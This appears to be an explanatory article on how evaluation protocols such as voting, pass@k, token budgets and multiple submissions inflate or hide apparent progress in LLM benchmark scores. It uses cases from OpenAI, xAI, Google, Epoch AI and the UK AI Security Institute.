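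Guessing is also a serious problem when answers are short. On a multiple-choice benchmark with four options, such as GPQA, random guessing has a pass@1 of 25% and a pass@10 of 94.4%. AIME has 1,000 possible answers, so guessing adds little at small k, but it would still give a pass@1000 of 63%. In Brown and colleagues' tests, Pythia-160M, a very small model, went from 0.27% on MATH with one sample to 57% with 10,000, which is weak evidence that it can do the mathematics.

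Some protocol descriptions do not make clear which of these measures was reported. In its 2025 account of o1 and o3, OpenAI says that on SWE-bench Verified it gave each model five tries to generate a candidate patch and averaged the results over three trials. The score would be a pass@5 if the hidden tests decided whether a try had failed, but close to pass@1 if the model tried again only when it had produced no usable patch.

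## How much do reasoning and token budgets raise a score?

Voting and best-of-n use extra computation to generate more answers, whereas a larger budget allows more computation within one attempt. The effect of a larger budget on a score depends on the kind of budget.

A hard token limit can stop a model before it reaches an answer. Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* on 14 simple tasks, such as adding and sorting lists of numbers. Without a limit, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning scored 72.2% and used about 6,000 tokens per question. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, it scored 53.5%. Phi-4, the version without reasoning training, scored 78.9% with about 380 tokens per answer, so the same limit would rarely affect it.

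An effort level changes how long the model tends to reason before stopping on its own, without imposing a cutoff.

An agent's total budget covers every token in a run, usually including earlier text the model re-reads at each step. It limits how many commands the agent can try, how often it can revise its work, and how many answers it can submit if the protocol allows several.

### Budget forcing

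Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) give the simplest controlled demonstration in *s1*. They trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 examples of written-out reasoning, then controlled the length of its reasoning with a method they call *budget forcing*. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the marker that ends it, followed by "Final Answer:", and the model gives its best answer so far. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker when the model would otherwise stop and add the word "Wait". The model then continues and often rechecks its work. In one example, it counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" and finds three.

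Budget forcing raised the model's scores on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, on GPQA Diamond from 56.6% to 59.6% and on MATH-500 from 92.6% to 93.0%. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the protocol accounts for the whole difference. However, the AIME gain is only two questions out of 30.

On AIME, the gains leveled off by the time Muennighoff and colleagues had blocked six of the model's attempts to finish, and blocking too many could send it into repetitive loops. When they instead asked for up to 512 reasoning steps, 12 of the 30 responses exceeded the context window (the most text the model can handle at once), and the score dropped sharply.

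The method of extending the budget also affected the score. The model's GPQA score fell from 57.6% to 55.1% when it had to continue twice without any added word, but rose to 59.6% when "Wait" was added each time. Stating a token limit in the prompt worked poorly because the model could not reliably count its own tokens.

Muennighoff and colleagues also sampled answers repeatedly until all of them were under a length limit, and found that accuracy dropped as the limit rose. They suggest that short answers tend to come from attempts that started on the right track, while long ones often contain mistakes and backtracking. This correlation helps length-weighted voting, but it does not mean that a larger token budget makes a model less accurate.

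### Scores as curves

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, treats a score as a function of the tokens, time or money spent. If the score levels off early, a single result at a reasonable budget describes the model well. If the score is still rising when the test stops, the result depends on the budget the evaluator chose. The evaluator can then report the score at which the curve levels off, if it does, or the amount of tokens, time or money the model needs to reach a fixed score. The second measure has no finite value for a model that never reaches that score.

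An evaluator can plot score against budget by running the test separately at each budget, or by running it once at a large budget and recording when the model solves each task. METR notes that the two methods give comparable results only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on what it expects to happen later. A model that can see its remaining budget, as in Epoch AI's SWE-bench harness, may behave differently halfway through a two-million-token run than near the end of a one-million-token run.

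### The AI Security Institute study

The broadest set of such curves comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested three generations of models from each of two developers: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. They used five main benchmarks:

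- Terminal-Bench 2.0, with command-line tasks
- SWE-Bench Pro, with software engineering tasks
- FrontierMath, with expert-level mathematics
- Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), with expert questions from many disciplines
- HealthBench Hard, with medical conversations that a judge model marks against doctors' criteria

All the models worked in the same simple agent loop, with a limit of 5 to 30 million tokens per run. When the running text passed 130,000 tokens, the harness replaced earlier turns with a summary written by the model. A model could submit up to 999 answers per run, but the run ended early if a judge model found three consecutive answers equivalent.

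McFadyen and colleagues ran every task five times in each of two feedback conditions. In one, the harness only confirmed that it had saved the answer. In the other, it reported whether the answer was correct, or how many points it had earned on HealthBench, and ended the run at the first fully correct answer. All models ran at a high effort setting and could use up to 16,000 reasoning tokens per call, so the study varied how long an agent could work but kept the reasoning budget for each step fixed.

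McFadyen and colleagues needed to know other evaluators' budgets to measure the gain, but these often go unreported. Of the 61 published sources they checked, 42 did not report a token limit and 28 did not report how many submissions a model could make. They estimated typical token budgets for Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro from published limits on time and turns.

The table shows the gain averaged across the six models and both feedback conditions, with the spread after the ± sign. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in budget.

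| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget | Study's budget | Gain in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 ± 11.0 | 11.7 |
| HLE | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 ± 10.4 | 6.3 |
| Terminal-Bench | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 ± 1.0 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 ± 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 ± 0.4 | 0.1 |

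On FrontierMath and HLE, the spread across models is almost as large as the average gain, so the average doesn't reliably predict how much any one model will gain. FrontierMath is also the weakest evidence here, because it has only 12 tasks, each worth 8.3 points. Those tasks come from the benchmark's public set, which newer models may have seen in training.

The small gain on Terminal-Bench is misleading because the budget rose by only 37%, from 7.3 million tokens to 10 million. Per tenfold increase in budget, the gain is close to FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. The starting budget was also the top of a typical range that begins at about 930,000 tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary for general readers, reports a rise of about 25% on software engineering tasks between 1 million and 10 million tokens. A one-point correction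 would be far too small for a Terminal-Bench series whose early scores used a budget of about 1 million tokens.

The flat curves may partly reflect a rule that ended runs when the model kept giving the same answer, since a curve cannot rise after its runs have ended. Few runs spent their full budget. In the condition without feedback, the rule ended between 92% and 100% of runs on the four benchmarks other than Terminal-Bench. On Terminal-Bench, 34% ran out of tokens.

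McFadyen and colleagues also drew on AISI's earlier cybersecurity tests, which had higher limits and a partly different set of models. In 71 capture-the-flag tasks, where the agent must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. About 8% of the tasks needed at least 10 million. AISI's longer test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

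AISI compared the fewest tokens any agent needed for a task with the time a skilled human would take. The relationship is roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0, so a task that takes a human ten times as long needs about five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. The fit covers only cybersecurity and software tasks, and individual tasks vary widely around it.

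### Credit for any correct submission

In the main results, McFadyen and colleagues count a task as solved from the model's first correct submission, so a model without feedback keeps the credit even if it later replaces that answer with a wrong one.

This resembles pass@k, since the evaluator uses the answer key to identify the correct answer, but the submissions are not independent. The model can build on its earlier answers, and with feedback it is also told that they were wrong.

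The extra submissions raised scores a lot. On HLE, the average score rose from about 24% for the first submission to about 42% when any submission could count. The gain was 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On the other benchmarks, the average gain across the two conditions ranged from 6.4 points on FrontierMath to 14.4 on SWE-Bench Pro. These gains overlap with those from larger token budgets, since a longer run leaves room for more submissions, so the two cannot be added together.

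On HealthBench, further submissions added 14.2 points, while the larger token budget added only 0.3. Most of the gain from further submissions came within three submissions, which may fit into the typical budget of 16,000 tokens. The two figures also use different scales, since the 14.2-point gain counts a response as a success if it scores at least 0.38, while the 0.3-point gain is based on average scores.

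McFadyen and colleagues then rescored the runs without feedback, counting only the first or only the last submission. Scores fell on most benchmarks, and fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. They report no drop on SWE-Bench Pro, but this can be true only when the last submission counts. Even without feedback, scores on that benchmark were 12.7 points higher when any submission could count than when only the first did. In a small pilot, using a language model to choose among the submissions recovered much of the lost score on some benchmarks.

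For a user without a checker, the score on the first or last submission is more relevant. Users usually have no checker for questions like those in HLE, the benchmark that gained the most from feedback.

### Why newer models gain more from large budgets

McFadyen and colleagues compared the models' release dates with their scores using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two orderings are the same and −1 if they are opposite. Newer models scored higher at the largest budget on almost every benchmark. The correlation was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.87 on Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, 0.73 on HLE and 0.41 on SWE-Bench Pro, but only 0.07 on HealthBench.

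The slope of the curve, meaning the gain per tenfold increase in tokens once a model has begun to solve tasks, measures how well the model uses extra tokens. A higher final score does not prove better use, since the model may have been ahead from the start. The correlation between slope and release date was 0.94 on the capture-the-flag tasks, 0.60 on both FrontierMath and Terminal-Bench, 0.20 on SWE-Bench Pro, and close to zero on HLE and HealthBench.

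The evidence that newer models gain more therefore comes mainly from three benchmarks, and it is strongest for cybersecurity. If six models were ordered at random, the correlation would be 0.60 or higher about 7% of the time.

McFadyen and colleagues split the progress between model generations into three parts. *Reach* is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs. *Reliability* is how often it solves the tasks within its reach, and *efficiency* is how many output tokens it needs to solve them. The table uses their regression estimates to compare the oldest and newest models on a task of average difficulty.

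| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag | +49 | +22 | −75% |
| FrontierMath | +63 | +61 | no clear change |
| Terminal-Bench | +25 | +15 | −33% |
| HLE | +19 | +22 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +10 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +4 | +10 | −19% |

Better efficiency moves a model's curve to the left, so even an evaluation with a small budget can detect it. Such an evaluation may miss greater reach, because the newly solvable tasks are often hard and need long runs. On FrontierMath, Terminal-Bench and the capture-the-flag tasks, reach increased more on harder tasks.

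Newer models might look less efficient than they are, because the harder tasks they solve also need more tokens. McFadyen and colleagues checked this by comparing models only on tasks that all of them could solve, and the overall pattern held. They could not run the check on FrontierMath, where only four tasks qualified. Newer models also did worse than their predecessors on some tasks, roughly 10–30% depending on the benchmark, according to AISI.

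In earlier work on cyberattack tasks, AISI found that many older models stopped improving early because they lost track of their situation or failed to recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, newer models have productively used 10 to 50 times the usual token budgets.

Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 benefited from extra computation only up to about the largest amount they had used per task in training. Some newer models seem to keep improving beyond that point, which Tillman calls "compute extrapolation". But they may simply have trained on longer tasks, which outsiders cannot easily check because laboratories do not publish how much computation they use per training task.

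Evaluators who raise a benchmark's token limit should measure the effect on newer models too, because a correction based only on an old model could be too small for them.

### One long run or several short ones

An evaluator can spend a fixed number of tokens serially in one long run or in parallel across several shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two by dividing each benchmark's full token limit among ten runs and calculating pass@10.

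| Benchmark | One run | Ten runs, same total tokens |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% |
| HLE | 41.7% | 60.6% |
| Terminal-Bench | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |

Splitting a token budget across several runs helps only if each run still has enough tokens to make progress. Ten runs began to outscore one at a total of about 23,000 tokens on HealthBench and 219,000 on HLE, but only at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath and 23 to 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro. On all five benchmarks, newer models tended to benefit less from splitting. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower with ten short runs than with one long one.

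Pass@10 favours parallel sampling because it assumes a perfect selector. Serial reasoning can score higher when a vote chooses the answer. *The Sequential Edge* (2025) compared the two methods on GPQA Diamond with a Qwen3 model and equal budgets of 2,000 to 16,000 tokens per question. Repeatedly refining an answer scored 6.6 to 8.9 points higher than voting over parallel answers.

Some tasks also need each step to build on the last. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Google's Gemma 3 12B on long sequences of simple operations. Voting over many answers produced without written-out reasoning was less accurate than reasoning with the same number of tokens.

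Results on code are mixed. *Fewer Bits, More Tries* (2026) compared one attempt with reasoning to eight attempts without it, using public tests to select one of the eight programs. The single attempt scored 1.3 points higher on HumanEval+, the eight attempts scored 1.3 points higher on LiveCodeBench, and the two were within 0.2 points of each other on MBPP+.

The better choice can also change during a run. Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Agents Slow Down*, which tested four agents on 14 open-ended problems, such as making a program run faster. They gave each agent up to 100 million tokens per problem and tracked its best solution so far. Because each problem has its own scoring scale, they converted the results to Elo ratings, in which a lead of d points means odds of 10^(d/400) to 1 of winning a comparison.

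These ratings provide a simple baseline for parallel sampling. If an evaluator draws n + m independent attempts from the same agent, each is equally likely to be the best. The best of the n attempts therefore beats the best of the m with odds of n to m, which gives a lead of

d = 400 log₁₀(n/m)

Making ten times as many attempts raises a score by exactly 400 points on any problem, provided there are no ties. At first, several of the four agents gained more than that from a tenfold increase in tokens, so continuing a run was better than starting again. At the largest budgets, all four gained less than that in the pooled results.

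Liu and colleagues used the crossing point to decide how to divide 100 million tokens on a shape-packing problem. Three sessions scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones. The best number of sessions depends on the crossing point, which differs between agents and problems. The number of sessions sharing the budget is therefore an important part of the protocol, and a label such as "100 million tokens per task" omits it.

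### Where a larger budget changes little

On basic arithmetic, Srivastava and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 scored 97% at low, medium and high effort, although it used about 8% more tokens at the higher settings. GPT-5 scored 97% at both medium and high effort. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 92% with reasoning turned off, one point higher with a moderate budget, and 92% with the maximum budget.

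Models that already score 97% have little room to improve, but scores can also stay flat well below 100% as the token budget grows. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached its best score, 90%, with the smallest budget tested, 128 tokens. On HealthBench, no run earned full marks, yet larger budgets barely raised scores. McFadyen and colleagues suggest that the models may have lacked the medical knowledge, or that the judge or the harness may have limited the scores.

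Even on easy tasks, a token budget lowers a model's score if it is too short for the model's usual answer, as Phi-4-reasoning's drop under the 1,024-token limit shows.

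## When does a change of protocol look like a jump in capability?

When a new model is tested under a new protocol, a higher score is most misleading if the old and new models are close in ability, because the change of protocol can then account for much of the increase. Fully separating the two effects requires four scores, one for each model under each protocol.

### Dividing a rise between model and protocol

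Suppose an evaluator tests an old and a new model under both an old and a new protocol:

| | Old protocol | New protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | a | b |
| New model | c | d |

A series that changes both at once goes from a to d. That rise splits in two ways, depending on which change comes first:

Model first: d − a = (c − a) + (d − c)

Protocol first: d − a = (b − a) + (d − b)

The model effect is c − a in the model-first order and d − b in the protocol-first order. The two differ by d − c − b + a, known as the interaction, which is how much more the new protocol helps the new model than the old one. Neither order is more correct, so a sensible convention is to average them:

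Model effect = ½[(c − a) + (d − b)]

Protocol effect = ½[(b − a) + (d − c)]

The two averages always add up to the full rise. They follow the same rule as the Shapley value in game theory, which divides a joint gain by averaging each contributor's added gain over every order in which the contributors could have joined. Splitting the interaction equally is a choice rather than a finding about the models, so the results from both orders should appear beside the averages.

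The o1 announcement gives all four AIME 2024 scores for GPT-4o (9.3% with one answer, 13.4% with 64 votes) and o1 (74.4% and 83.3%). Comparing GPT-4o's single-answer score with o1's voting score gives a rise of 74.0 points. If the model is changed first, the new model adds 65.1 points and voting adds 8.9. If voting is introduced first, it adds 4.1 points and the new model adds 69.9. Averaged over the two orders, the new model adds 67.5 points and voting adds 6.5, about 9% of the rise.

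The same calculation gives very different results for other pairs of scores OpenAI published. Each row compares the older model's single answers with o1's 64 votes.

| Comparison | Rise | Model effect, one answer | Model effect, 64 votes | Average model effect | Average protocol effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4o to o1 | 74.0 | 65.1 | 69.9 | 67.5 | 6.5 |
| AIME, o1-preview to o1 | 38.7 | 29.8 | 26.6 | 28.2 | 10.5 |
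| GPQA, GPT-4o to o1 | 27.4 | 26.7 | 21.9 | 24.3 | 3.1 |
| GPQA, o1-preview to o1 | 4.7 | 4.0 | −0.3 | 1.85 | 2.85 |

On AIME, voting's share of the gain grows from 9% to 27% when the older model is o1-preview, which is much closer to o1 in ability. On GPQA, the rise from o1-preview to o1 comes almost entirely from the model or entirely from voting, depending on which change is counted first, so the average of 1.85 points describes neither result well.

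Averaging across protocols can also hide a change in which model is ahead. On MMLU, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra each lead by about 2.7 points under one of the two protocols, so the average difference between them is almost exactly zero.

Often one of the four scores is missing. OpenAI published o1's score of 93% on AIME with 1,000 ranked samples, but no such score for GPT-4o. The rise of about 84 points can therefore be split only by changing the model first and then the protocol, which attributes 65 points to the model and 19 to the new protocol. If OpenAI had published only the 93% for o1, the rise could not have been split in either order.

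The starting score can be uncertain too. The o1 announcement gives GPT-4o's average AIME score as 12% in its text and 9.3% in its appendix table. This 2.7-point difference is about two thirds of what GPT-4o gained from a majority vote over 64 samples.

### Does longer reasoning count as capability?

The 65.1-point model effect on AIME is based on treating pass@1 as the same protocol for both models, but o1 also had a much larger reasoning budget. Unless otherwise stated, OpenAI ran o1 at the maximum test-time compute setting, and OpenAI's chart shows o1's pass@1 on AIME rising steadily with the logarithm of compute. Part of the apparent model effect therefore depends on extra computation.

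One view is that o1's gain from longer reasoning still counts as capability. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to correct its mistakes and to try another approach when one fails. GPT-4o did not have that training, and voting over 64 answers added only 4.1 points to its score while using about 64 times as many tokens as one answer. Users also get the benefit of o1's longer reasoning in a single response, without sampling several answers and selecting one.

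The opposing view is that longer answers use more computation, so a series meant to show what models can do with a given amount of computation should count the larger budget as part of the protocol. Results for o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model released in January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025), support this view. On AIME 2024, o3-mini was about level with the older o1-mini at low effort, level with o1 at medium effort and ahead of both at high effort. The measured progress from o1-mini to o3-mini therefore ranges from almost nothing to more than the gap between o1-mini and o1, depending on the effort setting.

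These views correspond to the two orders of subtraction. If GPT-4o would gain nothing from a larger reasoning budget, the protocol-first order attributes all 65.1 points to the model. The model-first order requires o1's score with a budget as small as GPT-4o's, which would probably be well below 74.4%. It attributes the difference between that score and 74.4% to the budget. OpenAI did not publish the small-budget score as a number.

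Whether o1's reasoning counts as part of the model or part of the protocol depends on the purpose of the series. It belongs to the model if the series tracks the best answer a user can get from one question, but if the series tracks ability at a fixed cost, the reasoning budget has to be a separate factor. Voting is easier to classify as part of the protocol, because an evaluator can apply it equally to old and new models.

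### Minerva on MATH

Google's Minerva produced one of the largest jumps in any mathematics series in 2022. Lewkowycz and colleagues list 6.9% as the best earlier published score on MATH and 50.3% for the 540-billion-parameter Minerva, using the most common of 64 sampled answers to each problem. The same model scored 33.6% with greedy decoding, so voting accounted for 16.7 points of the 43.4-point rise, or 38%.

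Some of the remaining 26.7 points came from an outdated baseline, because the 6.9% was the score of GPT-2, a much older and smaller model. Lewkowycz and colleagues also tested OpenAI's davinci-002, which scored 19.1% with one answer per problem. The full rise divides into 12.2 points from GPT-2 to davinci-002, 14.5 points from davinci-002 to Minerva with one answer per problem, and 16.7 points from voting.

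Comparing Minerva with PaLM, the model Google built it from, better shows what the extra training achieved. PaLM 540B scored 8.8% on MATH, while Minerva scored 33.6% with greedy decoding and no voting, a difference of 24.8 points. With voting, Minerva's lead over PaLM grew to 41.5 points. If the change of model is counted first, voting accounts for 40% of that lead.

Calculating the effects in protocol-first order requires a voted score for PaLM on MATH, which the Minerva paper does not give. Still, the other results suggest that the model effect was at least as large with voting as without it. It would be smaller than 24.8 points only if voting raised PaLM's score from 8.8% to more than 25.5%, almost tripling it. Voting multiplied the MATH scores of the three Minerva models by only 1.5 to 1.8. If it had doubled PaLM's score to 17.6%, the model effect with voting would be 32.7 points.

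GSM8K shows the opposite pattern, and all four scores are available for it. PaLM scored 56.5% with greedy decoding and 74.4% with voting, while Minerva scored 58.8% and 78.5%. Minerva's voted score is 22.0 points higher than PaLM's greedy score, but the change of model accounts for only 2.3 points if we compare greedy scores, or 4.1 if we compare voted scores. On the average of these two estimates, voting accounts for 85% of the rise. A series with only PaLM's greedy score and Minerva's voted score would show a jump about as large as Minerva's real gain on MATH, even though the model had barely improved on GSM8K.

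Lewkowycz and colleagues avoided that mistake on GSM8K, because the earlier best score they list is PaLM's voted 74.4%. For MATH, the same row of their table lists GPT-2's 6.9%, because no voted result was available. Subtracting that row from Minerva's best scores therefore compares two voted scores on GSM8K, but a voted score with an unvoted one on MATH.

On the science and mathematics subjects of MMLU, Minerva 540B scored 63.9% when Google took the answer option to which the model gave the highest score, and 75.0% when the model wrote out its reasoning and Google took a vote over 16 samples. The table does not show how much of the 11.1-point gain came from the written-out reasoning and how much from the voting.

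Mixing protocols can make a smaller model appear better than a larger one. On MATH, the 62-billion-parameter Minerva scored 43.4% with voting, 9.8 points more than the 540-billion-parameter version scored with greedy decoding. When both used the same decoding method, the larger model led by 6 to 7 points.

### The Grok 3 chart

In February 2025, a chart of AIME 2025 scores led to a public argument between employees of xAI and OpenAI. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) reported that Grok 3, with its reasoning mode on, scored 93.3% using "our highest level of test-time compute (cons@64)", which takes the most common of 64 answers to each problem.

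The chart put this next to a single-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the scores on both sides:

| Model | One answer | 64 votes |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% | not given |

With one answer each, Grok 3 scores 9.3 points below o3-mini. Voting adds 16.0 points to Grok 3's score, so comparing its score with voting to o3-mini's single-answer score puts Grok 3 ahead by 6.7 points. The same change moves Grok 3 mini from 4.6 points behind o3-mini to 4.2 points ahead.

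The published scores do not show whether Grok 3 or o3-mini would win with 64 votes each, because o3-mini has no voted score. To match Grok 3's voted score, o3-mini would need to gain 6.7 points, or two of the 30 questions on the two AIME 2025 exams. Both Grok models gained more than that from voting, but o3-mini started closer to 100% and so has less room to improve.

The two Grok models do have all four scores, and voting reverses their order. Grok 3 mini leads by 4.7 points with one answer, and Grok 3 leads by 2.5 points with voting. Whether the larger model is better at AIME therefore depends on the protocol, even within xAI's own results.

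Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, defended the chart by saying it followed OpenAI's practice. In its o1 and o3-mini announcements, OpenAI had used solid bars for single answers and shaded extensions for a vote among 64 answers. The newsletter article *OpenAI's o3* (Interconnects, 2024) had already noted that readers often missed what the shading meant. When Grok 3 launched, Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* asked what the shaded regions on xAI's charts showed and pointed out that the inference cost behind each score was unknown.

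Data Phoenix argues that the precedent does not support xAI's comparison. In the o3-mini announcement, voting raised the older o1's score, and OpenAI's point was that o3-mini beat it anyway with a single answer. That mismatch made the new model's lead look smaller than it was. In xAI's chart, voting raised the new model's score, so its lead looked larger than it was. Data Phoenix's argument seems stronger, although xAI did publish the single-answer scores that made the correction possible.

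Other participants objected that even single-answer scores are not comparable unless the models have similar compute budgets. The pass@1 label also doesn't indicate whether a model used tools. OpenAI's *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* reports a pass@1 of 99.5% on AIME 2025 for o4-mini with a Python interpreter. This is 12.9 points above the older o3-mini's score in xAI's comparison, but the interpreter could account for part of the difference.

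### o3 on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI

In December 2024, six weeks after the FrontierMath benchmark was introduced, OpenAI's preview of o3 raised the best known score from about 2% to more than 25%. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath, tested the released version of o3 and measured about 10%. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, points out that both the model and the set of problems had changed between the two tests.

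Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* says its results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness, more test-time compute or different problems. OpenAI used a set of 180 problems, and Epoch AI used 290. When the model version changes too, three factors differ: model, questions and protocol. Fully separating their effects would require eight scores, one for each combination of old and new factors, and an average over the six orders in which the factors can be changed. Only two of the eight scores are public.

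The change of problems probably cannot explain the whole gap. A score of 25% on 180 problems means at least 45 correct answers. Epoch AI's full base set had 300 problems, ten public and 290 private. If the 180 were all in that set, at least 35 of the 45 solved problems were private, even if o3 had solved all ten public ones. Solving the same problems again would give o3 at least 12% on the private set, even if it failed every newer problem. Epoch AI's result was slightly lower, so the model version or the protocol probably contributed.

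ARC Prize, a non-profit that runs the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, had tested a preview of o3 in December. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports that OpenAI confirmed the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and did not offer the preview's level of test-time compute.

OpenAI's smaller o3-mini shows a similar gap. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt when prompted to use a Python tool, but Epoch AI measured 11%. Epoch AI's harness also lets models run Python, so access to the tool does not explain the difference. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, attributed OpenAI's results to much longer reasoning than users could get, according to *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an essay by an employee of the European AI Office.

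The harness alone could also have a large effect. OpenAI reported that o3-mini at high effort scored 39% on SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a public harness, and 61% on the same 477 tasks with OpenAI's internal tools. The interface used to access a model can matter as well. Epoch AI cites a report from the developer MiniMax that its own interface raised a model's score on TAU-bench by 23 points over the standard one.

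Some observers took the December jump as evidence of much broader mathematical ability. According to the same essay, Glazer initially expected a model with 25% on FrontierMath to do very well at the International Mathematical Olympiad. But the essay reports that o3-mini, in its ordinary chat interface, did poorly on problems that require proofs. It attributes most of this mismatch to the type of problem, since FrontierMath asks for answers that a computer can check, and a smaller part to OpenAI's testing methods.

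Some of the increase was probably real. Epoch AI measured 10% for the released o3, about five times the earlier 2%, without OpenAI's internal setup. The comparison is not exact, however, because Epoch AI had changed its evaluation code since the early tests.

Epoch AI has since marked further breaks in the series. In November 2025 it raised the token budget tenfold, because models were increasingly exceeding the limit, and reran a selection of recent models. *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reports that Epoch AI found errors in 42% of the problems and released a version in June 2026 that corrected or removed the faulty ones. A rise in scores across either date could come from the new budget or the new questions.

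On ARC-AGI-1, OpenAI's scores jumped with the December preview of o3, then fell partway back when the company released the model. OpenAI's o1 had scored 32% at high effort. The o3 preview scored 76% with six samples per task and 88% with 1,024 samples, which took about 172 times as much compute. The released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. A series with one score per announcement would rise from 32% to 88% and then fall to 53%, which would look like a large gain in capability followed by the loss of much of that gain.

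Sampling explains 12 points of the preview's higher score, the difference between its two runs. The other 23 points, between the preview's lower score and the released model's 53%, have several possible causes. OpenAI told ARC Prize that the preview's training had included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset, but that it had not trained the released model directly on that dataset. The released model also failed to return seven of the 100 answers at medium effort, though solving all seven would have raised its score to only 60%.

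Missing answers could have produced another false jump at high effort. At that setting, the released o3 returned answers to only 37 of the 100 tasks, and those tasks tended to be easier. It solved 82% of them, 29 points above its 53% score at medium effort. Counting the missing answers as failures would lower the high-effort score to about 30%. ARC Prize left the high-effort result off its leaderboard.

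## When does a change of protocol hide real progress?

A score series hides progress when newer models are tested with less help than older ones were, or when the protocol is too restrictive for newer models to show their advantages. The first problem mainly distorts charts of the best score so far, because a score achieved with a lot of help can remain the record even after several better models are tested with less.

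### How a record stays flat

Suppose the best single-answer score on a benchmark is 60%, and a team reaches 80% by sampling many answers and taking a vote. If developers then publish only single-answer scores, and those rise by 10 points a year, the record stays at 80% for two years even though the models keep improving. In general, if the heavier protocol adds b points and single-answer scores rise by g points a year, the record stays flat for b/g years. The record rises sooner only if someone tests a newer model with a similarly heavy protocol.

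### The MATH record from August 2023 to September 2024

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Challenging Math Word Problems Using GPT-4 Code Interpreter*, set a record of this kind on MATH that August, with a score of 84.3%. They used a version of GPT-4 that writes and runs Python code as it works, and prompted it to check its answer with further code and correct the solution if the check failed. They sampled 16 solutions per problem and took a vote, giving more weight to answers that had passed the check.

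With code forbidden, the same model scored 60.8% with one answer. Allowing unrestricted code use raised the score to 69.7%, adding the code-based check raised it to 73.5%, and adding voting raised it to 84.3%. Code, including the check, therefore accounted for 12.7 of the 23.5 points gained, slightly more than the 10.8 from voting. Code use is a second difference between the two score columns below.

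| Date | New result | Best score, any protocol | Best single answer, no code |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | GPT-4 with code and 16 votes | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| December 2023 | Gemini Ultra | 84.3% | 60.8% |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 84.3% | 61% |
| April–May 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo with code and several agents; GPT-4o | 87.9% | 76.6% |
| Summer 2024 | Qwen2-Math-72B | 87.9% | 84.0% |
| 12 September 2024 | o1 | 94.8% | 94.8% |

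From August 2023 to the summer of 2024, the record rose by 3.6 points, while the best score for a single answer without code rose by 23.2. Almost all of the hidden progress came after March 2024. Until then the best single-answer score was flat too, since *Gemini* reports only 53.2% for Gemini Ultra and Claude 3 Opus barely passed the August 2023 figure.

Claude 3 Opus would not have raised the record even with majority voting. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (2024) reports that the model scored 73.7% with 32 votes and no code, 10.6 points below the score Zhou and colleagues had reached seven months earlier.

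The next models were much better, each beating Claude 3 Opus by at least 10 points, but none of their single-answer scores set a new record. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* lists those scores as 72.6% for GPT-4 Turbo, 76.6% for GPT-4o and 71.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The record rose only once before September, and that rise came from another heavy protocol. Lei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *MACM*, gave GPT-4 Turbo three roles. A "Thinker" proposed new facts about the problem, a "Judge" accepted or rejected them, and an "Executor" calculated the answer, using code where needed. The system scored 87.9%, compared with 72.8% for GPT-4 Turbo with a plain prompt and 80.1% with five votes. The plain-prompt score does not belong in the single-answer column, because GPT-4 Turbo appears to have used code with that prompt too.

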